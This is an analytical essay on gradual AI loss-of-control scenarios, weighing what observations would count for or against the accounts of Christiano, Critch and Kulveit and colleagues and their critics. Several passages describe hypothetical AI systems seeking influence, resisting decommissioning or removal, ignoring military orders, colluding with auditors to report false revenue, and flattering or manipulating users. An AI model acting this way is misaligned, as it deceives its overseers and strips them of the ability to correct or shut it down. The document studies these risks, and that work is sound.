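# Observations that would count against gradual AI loss-of-control scenarios

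## What the gradual scenarios claim and what they predict

Gradual loss of control is one of several hypotheses about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI). It describes a slow and eventually irreversible decline in human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human work and judgement. In the more familiar hypothesis, a powerful system deceives its makers, gains a decisive advantage and suddenly takes over. In the gradual scenarios, companies, governments and individuals instead hand over tasks one at a time, mostly for sensible reasons and often with good results, until the people nominally in charge can no longer change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this literature, finds that the various accounts all assume uninterrupted AI progress.

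A gradual loss of control should leave time to collect evidence for or against it, but whether that evidence is informative depends on what the scenarios predict at each stage.

### Optimizing the measurable

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes a slow catastrophe that comes from pursuing easy-to-measure goals at the expense of more important ones. For example, a campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep whichever works. Helping Bob figure out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder to improve this way, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded. Machine learning finds strategies by trial and error on a huge scale, so it improves persuasion faster than it improves good advice.

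People whose goal is hard to measure tend to pursue a proxy metric instead, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. For example, a police force that wants less crime counts reported crimes. At first the metric and the goal usually move together. Goodhart drift, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the growing gap between them as someone optimizes the metric harder. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) discusses CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime and officers' activity, with consequences for promotion and pay. On Clarke's account, it made cities much safer at first, and then officers began to under-report crime. In one year New York's reported crime rate was down 80%, while officers in interviews put the real fall at about 40%. Clarke took these figures from a podcast, so they are better as an illustration than as a measurement.

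In *What failure looks like*, Christiano extends the pattern to whole institutions. Profit tracks value to customers until companies find that manipulating customers and capturing regulators is more profitable. Police forces reduce the number of complaints by suppressing them. For a while people notice such failures and fix them with a better metric or an ad hoc restriction. Then the fixes become too complicated for unaided human reasoning, so people automate them too, and the automated fixes are again designed to optimize something measurable.

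Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story* gives a fuller version. Automated factories and investment funds produce a boom that people still roughly understand. Later, people judge the factories and funds only by results, such as whether the account balance goes up or the widgets sell. An AI financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People fix both problems by auditing the auditors and adding cameras and sensors, and the fixes work for years. By the end, machines have built most of the sensors, nobody can check them, and they fail without leaving a trace in any report. This is not Christiano's central forecast. He assumes that alignment is harder and society more competent than he expects, and he puts the story at roughly the 10th to 20th percentile on each count.

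Clarke gives five reasons why people wouldn't turn back once they saw where this was going. Whoever stops first loses out to competitors, and those who profit lobby against restrictions. The evidence stays ambiguous because every clear metric is rising. Society loses the skills it would need to do without the systems, much as it could not now give up electricity. Eventually the systems work against their removal, because being switched off would lower their scores.

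### Influence-seeking systems

The second part of *What failure looks like* adds a different worry, that training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whichever behaviour scores well, and such a system would score well too, since doing its job properly is a good way to be given more responsibility. A good record therefore doesn't show whether a system seeks influence or simply does what its owners intended. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, though he finds it very plausible that it would happen by default.

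Early on, these systems make themselves useful and look harmless. Occasionally one fails badly: an automated company takes money and disappears, or a law enforcement system resists being decommissioned. People respond to the small failures, and if they respond well, there may never be a medium-sized failure to warn them of a larger one. The catastrophe comes during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few automated systems fail, others follow, and people cannot recover. Christiano also allows for a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and find that the automated army ignores it.

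### The production web

Andrew Critch, an AI risk researcher, placed the problem in the market rather than in individual systems in a March 2021 post, *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. In his scenario, software that recommends business decisions becomes able to do most of a manager's job, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind. Heavily automated firms in materials, construction, real estate and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another because human partners are slow. With robotic manufacturing, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. The web sells people abundant cheap goods, and the workers it replaces leave with generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and they can't show harm under antitrust law because the test is consumer welfare and consumers are doing well. By the time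 people agree that the firms' objectives conflict with human survival, they depend on the firms for basic needs, and the firms go on to deplete farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Critch retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and again with banks that adapt instead of falling behind, and the outcome is the same. Competitive pressure drives the process whichever company or AI system takes each step, so fixing or closing one company would not stop it.

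### Explicit and implicit control

Christiano and Critch describe scenarios, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a general six-step argument for expecting scenarios like theirs to occur.

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly give people what they want, but nothing in their nature guarantees this.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human action, and their own reliance on human labour and thought.
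3. If AI makes the systems less reliant on people, both of these weaken, and the systems may drift from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will chase those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can worsen the others, as when a company turns economic power into political influence.
6. If several systems go wrong together, humans end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme unable to keep themselves alive.

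The argument depends mostly on the second step. People exercise explicit control on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy, or going on strike. They have implicit control because institutions need them. A government that lives on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them. It can't antagonize its soldiers too much, because they can refuse orders. Firms pay people because they need workers, and people can then spend the money on what they want. Kulveit and colleagues point out that labour's share of US GDP has stayed near 60% for over a century. Although nobody voted for this arrangement, it has probably helped ordinary people more than many policies that were put to a vote.

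The third step, about what happens when people are no longer needed, is an extrapolation from partial cases. The closest case the paper offers is the rentier state, a country that lives on oil revenue or similar income instead of taxing its citizens. Governments of this kind tend to be more autonomous from their populations, but they still need human officials and police. They therefore show what happens when implicit control weakens, but nobody has observed a state in which it is gone.

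The fifth step considers the obvious remedy, which is for the government to tax the profits and give everyone an income if AI takes over most paid work. People would keep their purchasing power, but they would depend on a government that no longer relies on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the state would have to be trustworthy enough to make up for what the economy no longer does.

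Explicit control could nominally survive all this. Elections would continue, and politicians would sign laws that AI systems had drafted and explained to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also allows that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. So an unchanged constitution is weak evidence that people are still in control.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

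Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, humans stay prosperous but steer a shrinking share of what happens, like a founder whose stake in a company falls from 60% to 5% as new investors come in. If the company grows fast enough, the founder is much richer but can no longer decide anything. In absolute disempowerment, humans can no longer secure even their basic needs. A pensioner experiences a mild form of this when newcomers to a booming town bid up rents until the pension no longer covers a flat, even though the town's accounts look excellent throughout.

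One state can lead to the other. Clarke uses the colonization of New Zealand as a precedent. Māori tribes sold land to the British for guns and metal tools, and each had good reason to trade, since tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. At first the Māori were better off in absolute economic terms. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Once established, the British turned to confiscation and war. The analogy is loose, because the British were a rival people with armies and settlers, but prosperity and loss of control coincided for a time.

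All the gradual scenarios include a period in which conditions improve. Christiano writes in *What failure looks like* that "people really will be getting richer for a while", and in his 2021 story people are "healthier and happier in every way they can measure". In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) retell the production web story with quality of life improving in almost every country before conditions worsen. Kulveit and colleagues expect GDP growth, lower crime and more efficient public services under relative disempowerment.

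Good welfare figures alone therefore don't contradict the scenarios. They do count against the claim that absolute disempowerment has already arrived, but hardly anyone makes that claim. In Christiano's version, looking prosperous is one of the measurable goals the systems pursue, so the figures could stay good after actual welfare had begun to fall. Testing the scenarios requires predictions about something other than welfare figures.

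### What should happen, and in what order

The gradual scenarios do predict other things, but seldom with dates, so the order of events is easier to extract than the timing. Christiano guesses that 3 to 30 years would separate a "kind of weird" world from one of runaway technological change, and sets his 2021 story near the short end. In a 2024 essay that Kulveit and colleagues quote, Critch gives a 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to advanced AI in a way that leads to extinction, with most of that probability between 2030 and 2040.

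| Scenario | Early | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimizing the measurable (*What failure looks like*, part one) | Metrics drift from their goals; people notice and repair them | Wealth and reported satisfaction rise; repairs need AI; experts disagree about whether anything is wrong; states that slow down fall behind | Large-scale attempts at repair fail against the systems' combined optimization |
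| Influence-seeking systems (*What failure looks like*, part two) | Systems are useful and look harmless | Single systems fail badly from time to time; people know of the danger but can't gauge it | Many systems fail together during a crisis, or stop obeying orders |
| Production web (Critch and Russell; Critch's 2021 post) | Management software spreads; goods get cheaper | Automated firms trade mostly with each other; audits reveal little; countries with strict rules loosen them or lose ground | People depend on firms they can't stop; vital resources run down |
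| *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues) | Firms and agencies adopt AI to compete; investment in human skills falls | Labour's share of income shrinks while GDP grows; elections continue but decide less | Necessities become unaffordable; protest no longer works |

The early column does little to distinguish the scenarios from their rivals, because an optimist about AI would also predict useful software, cheap goods and metrics that need occasional fixing. Much of what the column describes has already begun. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI alone. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents now carry out most of the research inside the leading AI companies, while people still set its direction and make the consequential go/no-go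 decisions.

The signs in the late column are distinctive but would appear too late to act on. By then, humans would have passed the point of irreversibility, after which they could no longer regain control without unbearable losses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano said such a point would come because people would have no alternative to the systems doing the work, and because the systems could stop them from going back.

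That leaves the middle of the scenario, for which Kulveit and colleagues propose their own indicators. Critics expect people to notice the trouble and respond well before then. Five kinds of evidence bear on who is right.

The most direct test concerns the human veto, meaning a person's practical power, not just formal right, to stop or change an automated decision. The scenarios predict that the right will outlast the power, so reviewers who still catch and correct the machine's mistakes would count against them. The scenarios also claim that dependence makes AI systems too costly to remove. Withdrawing a system already in use and returning its work to people, or to a system they chose, would count against that claim. If countries or companies keep to a shared limit on AI even though rivals stand to gain by breaking it, competitive pressure is weaker than Critch supposes.

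Evidence on metrics bears on Christiano's first mechanism. Checking whether a heavily optimized metric still tracks the welfare it stands for requires a held-out measure, one that nobody is optimizing. Surveys of wellbeing and trust might provide such a measure for whole populations, if they could detect a decline that the scenario assumes is slow and that rising incomes could hide.

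## What proponents say they would measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence over the economy, culture and the state, and list indicators for each. They don't say which values would be reassuring, so the readings in the right-hand column below are inferences from their argument.

| Area | Indicator | Reading that would count against the scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP | It holds steady after AI can do most paid work for less |
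| Economy | AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital | It levels off while AI is still getting cheaper and more capable |
| Economy | Share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make | Firms that keep people in charge hold their own against firms that don't |
| Economy | AI spending that nobody supervises | Firms bring it back under review as the sums grow |
| Economy | Wealth of AI-heavy and human-centred industries | Human-centred industries keep their share |
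| Culture | Share of popular content that people mainly made | It levels off although AI content is cheaper and just as good |
| Culture | Number and depth of relationships between people and AI | People with AI companions keep up their human relationships |
| Culture | How ideas and habits spread | Ideas that people reject die out even if AI systems keep repeating them |
| Culture | AI's ability to persuade, move people emotionally and create ideologies | People become harder to sway with experience |
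| Politics | Complexity of legislation | People can work out what new laws require without AI |
| Politics | AI's role in courts, policy and security | The state still needs officials, soldiers and police who can refuse an order |
| Politics | Effect of elections and other democratic mechanisms | Votes keep changing policy, including policy on AI |

The meaning of nearly all these measurements depends on what AI can do at the time. A labour share near 60% is uninformative while most jobs still need people, because proponents and critics both expect it. The same figure would be strong evidence against the scenario if AI could do most of those jobs for less. Wages are harder to interpret because, in a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues include, they rise as automation begins and then collapse before it is complete. A few years of rising wages would therefore be consistent with the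 model.

For corporate decisions, the results of competition matter more than how many of them are automated. If firms with strict human oversight kept their customers and profits for years in an industry where rivals had automated management, the argument from competitive pressure would be much weaker.

The amount of culture people produce can be a misleading measure of their influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that many Indigenous cultures in North America are in some ways more vibrant than ever, helped by digital media, but remain marginal in the states around them. Human culture as a whole could likewise flourish while having very little influence on society. Tracking how ideas spread would also mean watching for ideas that persist because AI systems keep reproducing them. Their example is "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing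 Chat in early 2023. Social media posts and news stories about it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. The harm was small, and AI companies usually modify their products to suppress this behaviour, which is mild evidence that people can still get rid of such patterns.

The complexity of legislation is probably the weakest political indicator, since laws were hard to read long before AI, and AI might make them easier to follow. A better indicator is whether votes still change policy. David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, told Rob Wiblin in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in August 2025 that politicians would promise to protect jobs from AI and then find no workable way to slow automation. He predicted that frustrated voters would try someone else, with the same result. A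 government that won on such a promise and kept it at a bearable cost would count against his prediction.

Kulveit and colleagues also want to track how problems spread from one area to another, for instance through AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation. If labour's share of income fell but workers kept their political influence, that would be evidence against such a spread.

### Missing reference points

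Kulveit and colleagues concede that for many of these systems they lack an external reference point for judging how well the system serves people. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests this is because humanity has no central authority and no explicit objectives, so nobody can check its performance against a stated goal. The paper defines control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. This definition is sensible, but the capacity is hard to quantify.

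Kulveit and colleagues start from the view that today's institutions are "fairly aligned" with what people want. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment* asks how aligned institutions would have to be to count as healthy, and whether a society that had already become worse at establishing facts could recognize that something was wrong.

In a comment on GideonF's *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (2025), David Manheim suggested a standard for human control. Under its extreme form, humanity has control if whatever it unanimously chooses will happen. Manheim argued that weaker versions already fail, because a majority of citizens in a liberal democracy can't reliably make a particular company switch off a data centre. Another commenter thought a supermajority could do it by getting a law through Congress, if people cared enough. They disagreed about how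 much control people have today, which should be easier to judge than how much they will have in the future.

Without a baseline, the indicators show only the direction of change. If labour's share fell from 60% to 50%, that would fit the scenario, but nobody could say how close it had brought people to the point of irreversibility. Kulveit and colleagues list such thresholds among their open research questions.

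Raymond Douglas, another co-author, returned to measurement in May 2025 in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects*. He asked for a representative portfolio of indicators that would somehow allow for whatever is important but hard to measure, along with forecasts of their future values. Forecasts would help a great deal, because a reading can only surprise people who have committed to an expectation. Douglas called this work "the project I most wish I could personally do" and admitted that he was not trying to do it.

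Douglas anticipates problems with using the results. Governments are an obvious audience, but they may have their own reasons to reduce human influence. Indicators are also proxies, so acting on one can make it unreliable (Goodhart's law). If a law required people to make half of a bank's lending decisions, the bank could hire staff to approve whatever the software proposed. Douglas expects red tape to fail in the long term, though he considers it crucial in the short term.

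Some public trackers already exist. *Tracking AI Influence*, a website about gradual disempowerment, gathers metrics and news on AI's influence over important social functions. The forecasting platform Metaculus has a 21-question AI Diffusion Index on how quickly society will integrate AI through 2030. It also has a 40-question index on threats to US democracy, which is closer to measuring human influence but covers threats of every kind.

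*AI amplified democratic backsliding* describes an index that combines 29 AI-specific indicators with 88 general indicators of democratic health to estimate how exposed each state is. According to the post, existing indices detect a threat only after it has materialized, when the damage may be harder to reverse than it used to be. That is a good reason to look for early triggers, but an exposed country's democracy hasn't necessarily weakened. The index would test the scenario only if someone later checked whether the exposed countries had done worse.

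### Telling empowering use from disempowering use

A measure of AI adoption can rise because people are getting more of what they want or because they are losing influence. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a LessWrong post that supports tracking disempowerment, raises this objection to many of the proposed metrics. If everyone uses AI to write all their code, they may have lost nothing important, and many people would be pleased. Another of Kulveit and colleagues' open questions is how to distinguish helpful augmentation from harmful displacement.

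One remedy in the post is to interview the people behind the adoption figures. Another is to use a formal measure of power, roughly how well placed someone is to achieve a wide range of possible goals. That measure could also mislead, because someone who holds a remote control for the universe but has no idea what the buttons do isn't particularly empowered.

The post therefore focuses on predictability. Artists who can realize a particular vision have more control than people who prompt an image generator and choose among the results, which is closer to curating. A commenter added the example of musical instruments. Programming sound waves directly can produce any sound, but a piano is more useful to a composer. If people could still predict the behaviour of the systems they relied on as those systems became more capable, that would count only somewhat against the scenario, because people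 can predict things they don't control, as prisoners often can with their guards.

The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered, though one study shows that the answer depends on when they are asked. In *Who's in Charge?*, Douglas, Duvenaud and two researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, value judgements that weren't their own, or actions that didn't fit their values. They didn't count loss of skill alone, such as forgetting how to navigate by the stars after getting GPS. Users gave the conversations of concern a thumbs-up more often than average. However, according to *Disempowerment patterns*, Anthropic's summary of the research, users who appeared to have acted on the output tended to rate those conversations poorly. A survey taken straight after use would therefore miss much of the regret.

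The same study is the most direct large-scale attempt so far to separate the two kinds of use. In 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, the most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs about reality, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 among conversations where users had left feedback. A change in who leaves feedback could explain the rise. The severity ratings also mostly measure the potential for harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

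The low rate is reassuring about chatbots, but it has limited bearing on gradual loss of control, which the study describes as more permanent and structural. For example, an accountant could lose her job to Claude even if she held accurate beliefs and acted on her own values in every conversation with it.

The last suggestion in the LessWrong post is to test the human veto by slipping bad decisions into a reviewer's queue and seeing whether the reviewer flags them or approves everything. A commenter liked the idea but warned that such tests are better at catching failures that are easy to specify in advance, and could miss an organization that ignores a correctly flagged problem for fear of liability or responds too slowly.

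### Continuation or break

Proponents disagree about whether gradual loss of control has already begun, which affects how much they can learn from present measurements. Manheim said critics could reasonably object that none of this is new, since companies already ignore laws and a few people already hold most of the power, and AI has had little to do with either. Judging by the order of the thread, it was David Krueger, also a co-author of the 2025 paper, who disagreed in a reply. Krueger counted himself in the "continuation" camp. He thought technologies that process information and model people were helping to turn money into influence well before current AI systems, and he offered algorithmic trading and marketing as possible examples. Manheim thought the trend was a couple of decades old at most.

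*Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, a later post by one of the paper's co-authors, says the process may already be under way through advertising, corporate media and money in politics. It also describes how organizations use rigid scripts and standard procedures to limit what their staff can decide, which doesn't require advanced software.

If the continuation view is right, present and recent evidence bears directly on the scenario. The case for the scenario would be weaker if money bought no more political influence now than before targeted advertising, or if organizations that relied on their staff's judgement were gaining on those that relied on scripts. But the further back the trend goes, the longer societies have lived with it without catastrophe, and the harder it is to say what AI adds. The post acknowledges that it is unclear how far back to trace the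 trend.

Duvenaud expects a sharp change once states no longer need their citizens for work or fighting. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", he told Wiblin. Before then, politicians who rely on AI advice may represent voters better than they do now. Afterwards, people might still live comfortably in luxury apartments for a long time while the machine economy keeps doubling, until land, energy or some other basic resource runs short.

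On this view, a healthy democracy in 2026 is weak evidence because it still needs its citizens. Better evidence would come from groups that lost their economic importance. Duvenaud's example is the English aristocracy, which owned land and had political connections but mostly missed out on the new industrial wealth. Groups that kept their influence after they stopped being useful would be evidence against his view. Douglas's list of cases worth studying includes Norway, which has oil wealth but hasn't become a rentier state, though it still needs human workers and officials.

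### What would change their minds

Kulveit and colleagues don't name any observation that would change their minds. Duvenaud did tell Wiblin that one of the fuzzier parts of the story is whether people who contribute nothing to a machine economy would keep their property rights, and that they might plausibly collect a small share forever. He still puts the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, at 70–80%. That figure covers more than the gradual scenario. In the future he considers most likely, the world moves partway towards gradual disempowerment before an alignment failure or a faster takeover interrupts it.

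Douglas comes closest to saying how the argument could be wrong. His 2025 post lists common objections and asks someone to work out the best version of each and the assumptions it needs. Some of these objections could be tested by measurement. One is that people could keep pace with AI by owning a share of it, much as an index fund keeps pace with the market. Household wealth data could show whether they were doing so. Another is that prosperity will grow faster than the human share of it shrinks. If that share fell from 60% to 5%, the economy would have to grow twelvefold for people to stay as rich as before. Growth on that scale would resolve the worry about absolute disempowerment, but not relative disempowerment. The objection that humanity will have every incentive to solve the problem on its own is harder to measure.

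## Why critics expect people to notice and respond

Most critics of the gradual scenarios accept that AI will take over a great deal of work, but they expect people to notice when this goes badly and correct it. Some expect this because mistakes are obvious, others because slow adoption leaves time to learn, because those who lose out will fight back, or because the people who own and run AI systems won't want to lose control of them.

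### Absurd answers and plausible ones

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a LessWrong post from late 2019, offers a precedent. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, which efficiently solves a large class of optimization problems. He later used it to plan his diet, and told his wife to feed him whatever the IBM 701 computer prescribed. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more rounds he gave up and ate a common-sense diet.

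According to the post, people usually try new methods on everything, find out where they stop being useful, and seldom do much harm in the process. People went on valuing love and justice after computers spread, though someone in 1950 might have worried that they would neglect both because neither reduces to arithmetic. The post also asks when the damage should start to show, since machine learning was already in wide use by 2019. Finally, it questions why Christiano singles out goals that are hard to measure, when deep learning has other weaknesses. GDP, for example, is easy to measure but has at most a few hundred data points, far too few to train on.

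If this argument is right, people should keep discarding systems that score well but serve them badly, before those systems do much harm.

Some commenters found Christiano's story more plausible. One thought it would apply only once AI was responsible for something like 90% of the economy, which has no real precedent. Another pointed out that Dantzig's computer only recommended a menu, which he could read and decline, whereas newer systems act on their own and make subtler mistakes. This commenter cited AI researcher Stuart Russell's argument that an algorithm rewarded for clicks can get more of them by making users' views more extreme and therefore easier to predict. That example is disputed, and the comment includes Yann LeCun's response that Facebook had changed this some time earlier.

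Dantzig's diet is weak evidence because anyone can see that a diet shouldn't include 500 gallons of vinegar. A hospital tool for predicting sepsis, made by the software company Epic, is a harder case. It looked accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its accuracy in testing came partly from cases doctors had already recognized. People could discover the error because they could check whether a patient had sepsis. Christiano worries about goals that can't be checked this way, such as helping a voter understand what she is choosing.

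### Time to adapt

The sepsis example comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter as much as electricity and to spread about as slowly. New AI methods affect society only after companies turn them into products and people reorganize their work around them. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor also reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as criminal risk scores, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

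The critics expect people to control AI systems by auditing them, restricting what they can access, and installing monitors that alert people when something looks wrong. People would also build in circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Stock markets added new ones after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The critics expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of control. They don't expect people to approve every decision an AI system makes. Like the proponents, they think reviewers would start approving decisions without checking them, or their employer would lose out to a less careful rival.

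Narayanan and Kapoor think companies will mostly want to keep AI under control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo was cautious and came out ahead. Cruise was more aggressive and fell behind, partly because it lost its licence, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. This is evidence against Critch's view that competition favours whoever hands over control fastest. However, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that caution did not win out in social media, where TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms and regulators were slow to act. People can usually trace a crash to the car, but researchers still dispute what recommendation algorithms have done to society. The harms from gradual loss of control would be far more like those of social media than like a car crash,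 so the success of cautious car companies is only mildly reassuring.

*AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI will spread slowly through consequential work even as it becomes more capable. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that a disappointing new model shouldn't make anyone more sympathetic to their view, nor a breakthrough less sympathetic, because what matters is deployment. In early 2025 they had seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks, even unregulated ones.

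They also predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The second prediction matters more here because a supervisor whom the system could talk into anything would formally have a veto but could always be talked out of using it.

Slow adoption would count against forecasts with dates, such as Critch's, but it wouldn't refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the paper sets no deadline for any of its six steps. On control, one of the paper's co-authors takes nearly the opposite view of the market. In a comment on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post criticizing the paper, the co-author expects safe AI to perform so much worse than unsafe AI that competition would stop people from using safe AI even if they knew how to build it.

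Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, which would let a state do without soldiers who can refuse orders. They also decline to say what comes after the world they describe, and the gradual scenarios may reach their late stages only then. They don't promise that institutions will cope, either. Their May 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, warns that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience (society's ability to absorb shocks) or resort to harsher and less effective measures later. Their view is partly advice, so if institutions failed to respond, they could say that nobody had followed it.

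### Opposition and conflict

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy, thinks the scenarios leave out people who fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he examines *Gradual Disempowerment* and a scenario by Kasirzadeh in which many smaller AI harms accumulate until society collapses. Both rely on feedback loops, and he finds that every loop makes matters worse and none provides negative feedback, in which growing harm provokes a response that slows it down.

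Past attacks on machinery give some reason to expect opposition to AI. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and rioters attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organize. People may also campaign against AI if they wrongly blame it for layoffs that bad management caused. Opposition could even begin before extremely powerful AI exists. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of such AI leads people to redirect its development or government. If many people believed a prediction that AI would disempower humans, their response could help prevent it.

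He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union has traditionally regulated markets and protected workers, the Chinese state tightly controls companies and public debate, and the United States relies largely on voluntary measures. AI might spread at different speeds and on different terms in each place, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe disempowerment as global and permanent.

Organized opposition would support Jedlička's view if it changed how employers or governments use AI, as Hollywood writers tried to do with their 2023 strike. Differences between countries would also support it if they lasted, instead of disappearing as each country copies whichever adopts AI fastest.

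His concessions make the argument harder to test. He grants that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest erupts without warning, so years of calm would not be evidence for or against his view. Societies have often corrected themselves, but he cautions that the ones that survived may give a misleading impression of the odds.

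Proponents' scenarios already account for resistance. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-enhanced security forces to prevent a revolution. Strikes also lose their force once employers no longer need the strikers, and in Christiano's version the countries that slow down fall behind. If a union wins limits on AI while its members are still indispensable, that is therefore only weak evidence against these scenarios. It would be much stronger evidence if workers kept those limits after AI could do their jobs for less.

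### Owners and their advisers

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes the most direct case for dealing with problems as they emerge. Its author calls it rough notes written after a couple of days with the paper, but the exchange with the paper's co-authors in the comments makes it unusually useful. It argues that by the time anyone could see an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup coming, it might be too late to stop. A gradual loss of control would be easier to understand once it was under way, and people could use powerful AI to help them respond. The author therefore suggests leaving most of the work on gradual loss of control until then.

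The post also challenges the claim that people will lose economic influence when they lose their wages. It asks who would receive the money instead:

- If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people.
- If AI systems do earn wages, competition among easily copied systems could push those wages down to the cost of the computing power they run on. They would then have nothing to save.
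- If they earn more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give it to people.

People who own capital could have AI systems invest for them, so they wouldn't need to understand the new economy. They would also be the paying customers for culture, which would limit how far it could shift against their interests. On this view, human-owned capital should gain roughly what human labour loses, and wealth that AI manages for people should keep pace with the economy.

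One co-author, evidently Jan Kulveit, answered that property rights depend on a state willing to enforce them. The post's author replied that this is already true. Another co-author said the dependence would become more dangerous, because a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. This co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada then had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. This restriction would hinder AI investors at least as much, but it would favour the people who were allowed to invest over everyone else.

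The author accepts that outcome as a serious risk, because most people own little capital and a state that doesn't need their work has less reason to look after them. But the author is not convinced by the final step, from most people losing control to everyone losing it. A few dozen people run the leading AI companies and the governments of the United States and China. If their AI systems were aligned, these people could ask them where events were heading, get truthful answers, and agree to change course. The author guesses that, with alignment solved, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

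Part of this disagreement is about what "aligned" means. Kulveit argues that the scenario still works if AI does what its developer wants and settles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, and that it fails only if alignment means something much stronger, such as carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. The post's author is far less worried even under the weaker definition. If AI systems were flawed but not seeking power, the author would expect millions of them, working at over 100 times human speed, to spend years improving alignment and probably succeed.

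Kulveit also doubts that a few dozen people control large states and companies, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. If a government's AI systems served the state, officials might come to approve whatever the systems proposed. If the systems served the president personally, the country would be moving toward dictatorship, and officials and citizens would resist. Kulveit's example of formal power without substance is His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. Medieval kings could spend the money its predecessors collected, but the king today cannot spend what it collects.

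A commenter objected that British kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded after a war with Parliament, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs knew of both cases. This supports Jedlička's expectation of open conflict, but it is not very reassuring, because the kings noticed, fought back and still lost.

Leaders might also see the problem and accept it. One co-author imagines someone taking a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do as it pleases afterward. Such bargains would pressure everyone else to make similar ones. Another co-author asks why better advice would help when political leaders already ignore good advisers and appoint bad ones.

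The post's author then tries to build the strongest version of the scenario. In it, around 20 companies in several rival blocs develop frontier AI. Customers prefer systems that flatter them, so companies stop selling ones that give unwelcome warnings, and eventually deceive themselves too. Hundreds of people would have to agree, and many believe that handing the future to AI is no loss. The author finds this more convincing than expected but still unlikely, because people need truthful AI for work they can check, and that honesty might carry over to everything else. It would count against the scenario if companies kept selling systems that told customers and executives what they didn't want to hear, even though flattery sold better.

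### Whose control

"Humans lose control" can mean that every human does, or that most do while a few keep it. The two critiques that discuss institutions most leave the second possibility open. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* treats extreme concentration of power as the more likely danger. Narayanan and Kapoor think accumulating harms are unlikely to be existential, but they count concentrated power and democratic backsliding among the most important risks if AI is a normal technology. Evidence that some people can still stop an AI system therefore counts only against the claim that every human loses control.

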